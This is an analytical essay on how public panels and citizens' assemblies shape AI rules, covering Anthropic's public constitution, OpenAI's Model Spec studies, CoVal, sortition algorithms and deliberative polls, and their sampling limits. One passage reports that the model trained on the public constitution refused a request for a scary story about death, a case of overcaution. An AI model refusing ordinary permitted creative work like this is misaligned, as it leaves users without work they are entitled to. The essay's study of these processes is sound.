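A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily in race, which its tools did not track. To take part, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Trial runs without these questions had drawn more spam. The researchers assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had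 heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it or read an article about it, so the panel was a sample of Americans who were already following AI.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and add their own. People in the trials had been unsure what to write, so the researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

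The researchers deleted duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements. They also removed demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, with an average of at most 139 votes each.

Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.) The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

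group-aware consensus = share of group A agreeing × share of group B agreeing

Suppose 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. Overall support is almost the same, at 85% and 86%, but the first statement scores 0.59 and the second 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, so only the second would have been included.

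*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers the objection, because about a third of the participants could block a principle that nearly everyone else wanted. But a minority can block a principle only if Polis identifies it as a separate group. People who stammer, for example, would probably be scattered across both groups, so the other participants could outvote them on how a voice assistant should treat pauses.

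Unsure voters make this worse. If 70% of each group agree with a statement and the other 30% choose "pass", it scores 0.49 and is excluded, although nobody opposes it. A statement that 86% support and 14% oppose is included. The formula therefore works against principles that matter a lot to a few people but that others have never thought about.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They matched the number so that the training would be more likely to work, not because 0.723 represents some meaningful level of consent. A longer list would have included less popular ideas. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

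The constitution leaves out contested questions. The panel voted on one statement that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won support from both groups, so the constitution does not address the choice. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes, but many of the statements were as general as "AI should be respectful", which hardly anyone would oppose. Their suggestion that public participation could "transcend partisan divides" is therefore too hopeful. They acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

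### A model that would not tell a scary story

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about keeping answers suitable for children or not seeming to give medical advice.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about the same on tests of maths (85.6% for the public model and 85.2% for the other) and general knowledge. Human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

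On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the public model matched every political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. Its constitution included impartiality, so a model can follow the public's rules and still give answers that are less like the public's.

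When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", but whoever proposed this may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, not ghost stories. One pair of answers can't prove that this principle caused the refusal. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The participants voted on sentences before the model existed, so their votes do not show that they would approve of its behavior.

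### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI also took part in a 2023 public exercise about AI's risks rather than values. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public", and added their own. They ranked avoiding overreliance on AI systems that nobody fully understands first and concerns about overbearing regulation last. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, and six participants later discussed their concerns with the company.

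The report on the exercise concludes that "People want regulation." But the wording of the task had already directed people's attention to safety, and a ranking shows which concerns people put first, not how many would support a law.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) studied the company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The study recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

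Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and gave reasons. They did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI then gave the Spec to its GPT-5 Thinking model and had it rank the same answers. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance would give 50%. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

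OpenAI concluded that participants "largely agree with the Spec", but the study measured agreement with a model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its rankings. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about which answers people like. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the study would provide little evidence about whether participants agree with the Spec.

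OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. The researcher realised that participants would want a chatbot to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

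OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. Some changes only clarified wording where participants already agreed with the underlying principle. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

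The reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about. Someone ranking four answers to a political question is unlikely to ask what would happen if a campaign sent similar messages to millions of voters. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as binding votes, but it also means OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

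Participants in Anthropic's study voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI's participants judged answers, but they didn't see the rules that might result. A company could address both limitations by showing people a proposed rule next to answers from models trained with and without it.

### How much one person's criterion counts

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria OpenAI's participants used to judge answers. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, with about 17 people per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Not many of the people judging it are likely to have known rural Senegal, because the group was small and a third of the whole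 panel lived in the United States.

No other participant saw the criteria that people wrote themselves, so each of these has only its author's rating. The researchers score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10. This keeps unusual ideas in the data, but a high score does not show that most participants liked an answer.

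The researchers also made a shorter version with no more than four compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal prompt, this version left out both a criterion for including Islamic context and one against religious commentary unless the user wanted it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their panel.

In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, and the group's average ranking favored it in about 75% of comparisons. Averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals, so a model that satisfies the average participant may still often give answers that many participants dislike.

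### The October 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It would be useful to know whether any of the five values came from a panel.

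News coverage of OpenAI's updated Model Spec does not credit a recruited panel. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports only that the company will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new version. Because this consultation is open, the replies will come mostly from people with strong views about chatbots.

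OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes many changes since the first version to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". But it also says that OpenAI's own staff write the text and approve the final version, so the panels can advise but don't decide what goes in.

The choice of questions also limits what a panel can influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and thought it was a mistake to play down "love humanity" and "be curious", which each used to have their own section. The 2025 study doesn't show whether the public would agree, because OpenAI based its prompts on 12 of the Spec's principles and neither of these was among them.

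### Which public?

The town with the AI parking appeals has an obvious public to ask, because the system decides only that town's appeals. The company that makes the underlying model has at least three. It could ask the model's users, who know it best. It could ask the citizens of one country, whose government can regulate it. Or it could ask everyone the model affects, including people who never use it, such as job applicants whose applications are sorted by a chatbot. Anthropic has tried the first two, by interviewing Claude users and surveying Americans.

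The choice can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80% of Americans and 50% of people everywhere else support a principle. These percentages and the share of users who are American are invented.

| Whose opinion | Share living in the US | Support for the principle |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 100% | 80% |
| A panel like OpenAI's | 33% | 60% |
| The model's users | 20% | 56% |
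| The world's population | 4% | 51% |

All four percentages are correct, but a company that reports only one of them as "public support" has made a political choice about whose views count. Requiring English narrows the public further, because most people in the world do not read it.

A global panel also needs to be much larger than a national one. If a company spread 1,000 people evenly over 20 countries, it would have only 50 in each. Even if it chose them at random, the margin of error for one country would be 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points. If 60% of the 50 Kenyans agreed with a principle, true support in Kenya could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The margin for a difference between two countries would be about 20 points, so only very large disagreements would be detectable. The usual three-point margin in every country would require about 20,000 people.

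The combined result is also less precise than it looks. If one of the 20 countries has 40% of their combined population, the 50 people sampled there must account for 40% of the result. If the other countries are all the same size, the overall margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 5.9. OpenAI's panel averaged only about 37 people per country outside the United States. Like most paid panels, it was made up of people who chose to take part, so these margins would not strictly apply to it.

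### New principles and public support

A small panel is much better at finding principles that a company has overlooked. If 5% of people in a country would propose a certain rule, a panel of 50 randomly chosen residents has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The Anthropic panel's principle about people with disabilities had no close match in the company's own constitution, and anyone could see that it was worth considering without knowing how many Americans supported it.

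When the goal is to find new ideas, a consensus threshold does more harm than good because it discards the least familiar ones. It would be better to read every statement, including those with few votes, and to seek out people with unusual needs instead of screening out those who don't follow AI. Ready-made criteria and example statements make the task easier, but they may steer people towards ideas the company already had.

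A company that says the public endorses a principle needs a sample that can show what share of the public does. None of these panels was a probability sample of its target population, and the companies and their partners have not always described them accurately. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the 2023 exercise produced a list that reflected "the key concerns of the US public". The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the panel that wrote rules for Anthropic's chatbot "a representative group of 1,000 Americans", although the screening had excluded everyone who did not follow AI news. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) was more careful, saying that Anthropic had "sought a roughly representative sample". Huang and colleagues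 wrote that they wanted to avoid claiming to represent the will of the whole US public.

In its report on the 2025 study, OpenAI mostly refers to "participants" and acknowledges that the English requirement biased the sample. But it also claims that its methods bring the Spec closer to "public preferences", which 1,000 people recruited this way cannot establish. Hitzig and colleagues were the most accurate when they wrote about the same panel five months later. They said their data could not support "strong claims about how people in general would respond", and published the conflicting criteria so that others could combine them differently.

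## Citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on AI

The panels that wrote or judged rules for chatbots answered individually on a screen, without hearing from experts or discussing the questions. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, give them several days of briefings and discussion, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, also combines briefings with discussion. But participants do not have to agree on anything, as *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains. Organisers survey them before and after the discussions to see how their opinions changed.

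### From 10,000 letters to 60 seats

Organisers usually start with a large random mailing, because few people will give up several days. The town with the AI parking appeals is small enough for the council to write to all 10,000 adults. Suppose 300 of them volunteer for two weekends and there are 60 seats. Graduates make up 30% of the town but half of the volunteers, so the council sets quotas to match the town.

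| | Adults invited | Volunteers | Seats | Each volunteer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 3,000 | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Without a degree | 7,000 | 150 | 42 | 28% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The quotas make the panel match the town in education, but they don't correct for anything else. Suppose the town is evenly split on the AI system, and opponents are twice as likely to volunteer as supporters, whatever their education. Then about 200 of the 300 volunteers are opponents, and a fair draw will give them about 40 of the 60 seats. A random draw from the people who answered the letter cannot remove the bias in who chose to answer. The council could add a quota for opinion, but it would first need a good survey of how the town divides. Some people may also be unable to take part, such as the carer who drives a neighbour to hospital and may not be able to get away for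 two weekends.

### Drawing a whole panel at once

A draw with one quota is easy, but organisers often set quotas for age, sex, education and district together. Older methods filled the seats one at a time, starting with the groups hardest to fill. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that these methods do not guarantee each volunteer a minimum chance of selection.

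*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for drawing a whole panel at once. A computer searches for panels that meet all the quotas, then draws one, using probabilities that make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The best-known version, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

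Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, which must go to one man and one woman, one under 40 and the other older. The volunteers are two young women, two older men, one older woman and one young man. Five pairs meet the quotas, since either young woman can serve with either older man, and the older woman can serve with the young man. If each pair were equally likely, the older woman and the young man would each have a 20% chance of a seat and everyone else 40%. Leximin gives the pair of the older woman and the young man a probability of one third and divides the other two thirds among the remaining four pairs so that all six people have a one in three chance.

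The computer could do this in several ways, such as giving each of the four pairs a probability of one sixth. It could also give one third to each of two pairs that have nobody in common, but then some volunteers could never serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) criticises earlier algorithms for leaving this choice to the details of the software. Its method spreads the probability as evenly as possible, which here means one sixth for each pair.

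Quotas also give people a reason to lie. A graduate in our town who claimed not to have a degree would raise their chance of selection from 12% to 28%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that Leximin is especially vulnerable to such lies because it raises low chances without limiting how high other people's chances become.

### Four days at a Swiss university

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. Its report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives an unusually open account of how the group changed at each stage. The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend. The organisers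 then drew 40 participants in a weighted lottery, with targets for age, sex, education and political position.

| | Answered (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in Vaud, EPFL's canton | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The lottery turned the surplus of graduates into a shortage but only partly corrected the other two imbalances. The opinions of the more than 6,000 people who did not answer are unknown. The organisers think the technical subject discouraged some who felt unfamiliar with AI. The participants also voted regularly in referendums, in a country where turnout is often below half, and the lottery had no target for how often participants voted.

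Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, introduced the participants to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. They also heard from two members of parliament, among others. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient.

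In a questionnaire at the end, 39 participants reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. EPFL reports no control group, so the change may have come from what they learned, from their hosts' enthusiasm or from thinking about the question again. EPFL said it would publicise the proposals and explore how to bring them into future debates.

### A weekend on chatbots in four countries

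Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, held in October 2023, was much larger and did have a control group. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, designed it as a deliberative poll. Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States as the participating countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would only answer the surveys. In total, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

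Participants received arguments for and against each proposal and then met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk. The groups agreed on questions for panels of experts. Before and after the weekend, participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience, even without telling them.

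| | Participants before | Participants after | Change | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

German support fell by 0.91 points among forum participants and by half as much in the control group, who only answered the survey twice. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but without the control group, the whole drop would have seemed to be an effect of the forum. Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were significant, when about seven would be expected by chance. The weekend therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals any effect was too small to detect. Chang and colleagues reply that it is also useful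 to know which opinions people keep after hearing the counterarguments.

They also report that the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose in every country, including from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Those figures cover only participants, so some of the rise might have happened even without the forum.

*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) said that Meta was publishing the results of its forum for others to use and would hold a similar one in more countries. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies backed a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final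 action. An executive at Cohere, one of the companies, said the views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the participants' preferences but no product that changed because of them. Companies can easily welcome advice they already agree with, so a recommendation that would cost them money would better test their commitment.

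### What the public would think

Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if people had good information and time to discuss the issue. Such a poll is appealing for AI rules because many people answer technical poll questions with opinions formed on the spot. But the claim holds only if participants resemble the public at the start and a different group or a different fair briefing would lead to much the same result.

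Chang and colleagues call the forum's participants "highly representative" and the results generalizable to each country's population, but the American sample probably included too many chatbot users. Weighting matched the samples to the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. However, about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, while the Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's question covered more chatbots and came a few months later, but those differences are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. The imbalance matters because people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals. The views of users and non-users generally moved closer together over the weekend, so the imbalance probably affected the final ratings less than the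 first ones.

The control group cannot correct for this, because its members had volunteered too, but it does provide evidence of a second round of self-selection. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Polarization* that the organisers divided the volunteers at random, so participants and controls should have given similar answers before the event. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about two of the 36 proposals, but Germany had 13. Only 40% of the invited Germans took part, while 81% of the controls completed the second survey, so those who attended probably differed from those who did not. Participants were warier than controls, for example, of chatbots using people's online activity (4.0 against 5.0 on the ten-point scale). Chang and colleagues consider these differences small, and in the other three countries no more than three proposals showed a significant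 difference.

A more direct test would compare the volunteers' answers before the event with those of the 10,868 people who told YouGov they were not interested. If the two groups agreed on most proposals, the claim that the volunteers represent the public would be much stronger.

### One vote short in Snohomish County

A citizens' assembly is usually far too small to estimate what share of the public holds a view. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State, which has over 870,000 residents, held one on how the county government should use AI. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 letters and chose 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 residents deliberated, but that was the number chosen.

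KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 35 recommendations won the required 80% of the vote. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department failed with 79%. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, one short of the number needed. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, true support could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%.

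Larger events can have the same problem when they report on subgroups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States but only 52 from Colorado.

Supporters can reply that assemblies are meant to find good rules, not to measure opinion. More than 95% of the Snohomish participants agreed that when an algorithm's decision harms a resident, a county employee should check it and offer a way to appeal. Our town council could use that idea for parking appeals, regardless of how many people in Snohomish County support it.

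Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organisation that ran the assembly, thought the overlap between groups' ideas suggested broad appeal. But the groups had heard the same speakers, and the organisers had moved people between tables. The overlap would be more convincing if several separate assemblies had reached the same recommendations.

### Who writes the briefing

Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist who took part in the Snohomish assembly, said the facilitators were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns". Youngblood answered that they had to keep the discussion focused on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to add as an appendix. The speakers included leaders of AI companies but no county employees. The county said it had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's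 independence. One councillor and several participants would have liked to hear from the staff.

Briefings can unintentionally steer people. The Swiss participants gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who are new to a subject may not notice what a speaker has left out. The participants also asked for research funding, but that doesn't prove Salathé influenced them, since universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey beforehand. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That would remove two sponsors with a stake in the outcome, but someone would still have to choose the speakers, and that choice could steer the participants.

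To settle this question, researchers have to vary one part of the event at a time, because control groups receive neither the briefing nor the discussion. In an experiment in the New Haven area of Connecticut, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in reverse order. Discussion changed opinions much more on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, than on the familiar airport dispute. Many AI rules are similarly unfamiliar, so discussion, and any bias in it, could change opinions a lot.

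Participants can also influence one another. Goyal and colleagues studied 617 people in 116 discussion groups at a 2021 event on political, climate and economic reforms. People moved further towards a proposal when more of the statements in their group supported it. This link was slightly weaker, but still present, among those who had not spoken about the proposal, and it was stronger in groups that gave better reasons. This is encouraging, but the study was observational and cannot prove that the reasons changed people's minds.

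Goyal and colleagues also tested whether people at two Meta forums simply drifted towards the average. They compared every pair of people and checked whether the one who was more in favour before the event was still more in favour afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

(This simplified version ignores ties.) If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, or the same fraction of the way to the average, τ stays at 1. τ was lower for participants than for controls on 97% of questions at the 2022 forum and 93% at the 2023 one. So participants did more than shift uniformly or converge on the average, although careless answers from tired people would also lower τ. The controls' opinions also moved closer together, merely because researchers asked them twice, so convergence in an assembly is not necessarily the result of deliberation.

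The council in our town could test its briefing by writing two fair versions, one that begins with the case for the AI system and one that begins with the case against, and assigning them to separate groups at random. If the groups reached very different conclusions, the council would know not to present either one as the town's view.

### Returning to a public that was not there

After several days of learning, participants no longer resemble the public they came from, which Fishkin sees as the purpose. But a government that follows their advice has to answer to voters who have not heard the same arguments. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and co-authors suggest spreading the participants' reasons through media coverage. If the sample was representative, those reasons should persuade some of the wider public.

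Referendums have occasionally tested whether the public agrees with a citizens' assembly. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly supported legal abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The questions were different, but the assembly and the public were on the same side. In British Columbia, 146 of 153 assembly members recommended a new voting system in 2004. Only 58% of voters supported it the following year, just short of the 60% it needed.

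No AI assembly has yet faced such a test. Snohomish councillors said they would consider adopting the recommendations into law. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* reports that Belgium's prime minister told the 60 members of a citizens' panel on AI that the outcomes "can feed into" European Union policies. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI.

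Our council could find out whether the town agrees with its panel without holding a referendum, by sending the panel's recommendations and the main arguments on each side to a random sample of residents who did not attend. If 90% of the panel wanted an official to review every appeal but only 50% of the sample did, the council could still adopt the rule, but it would have to persuade the town first.
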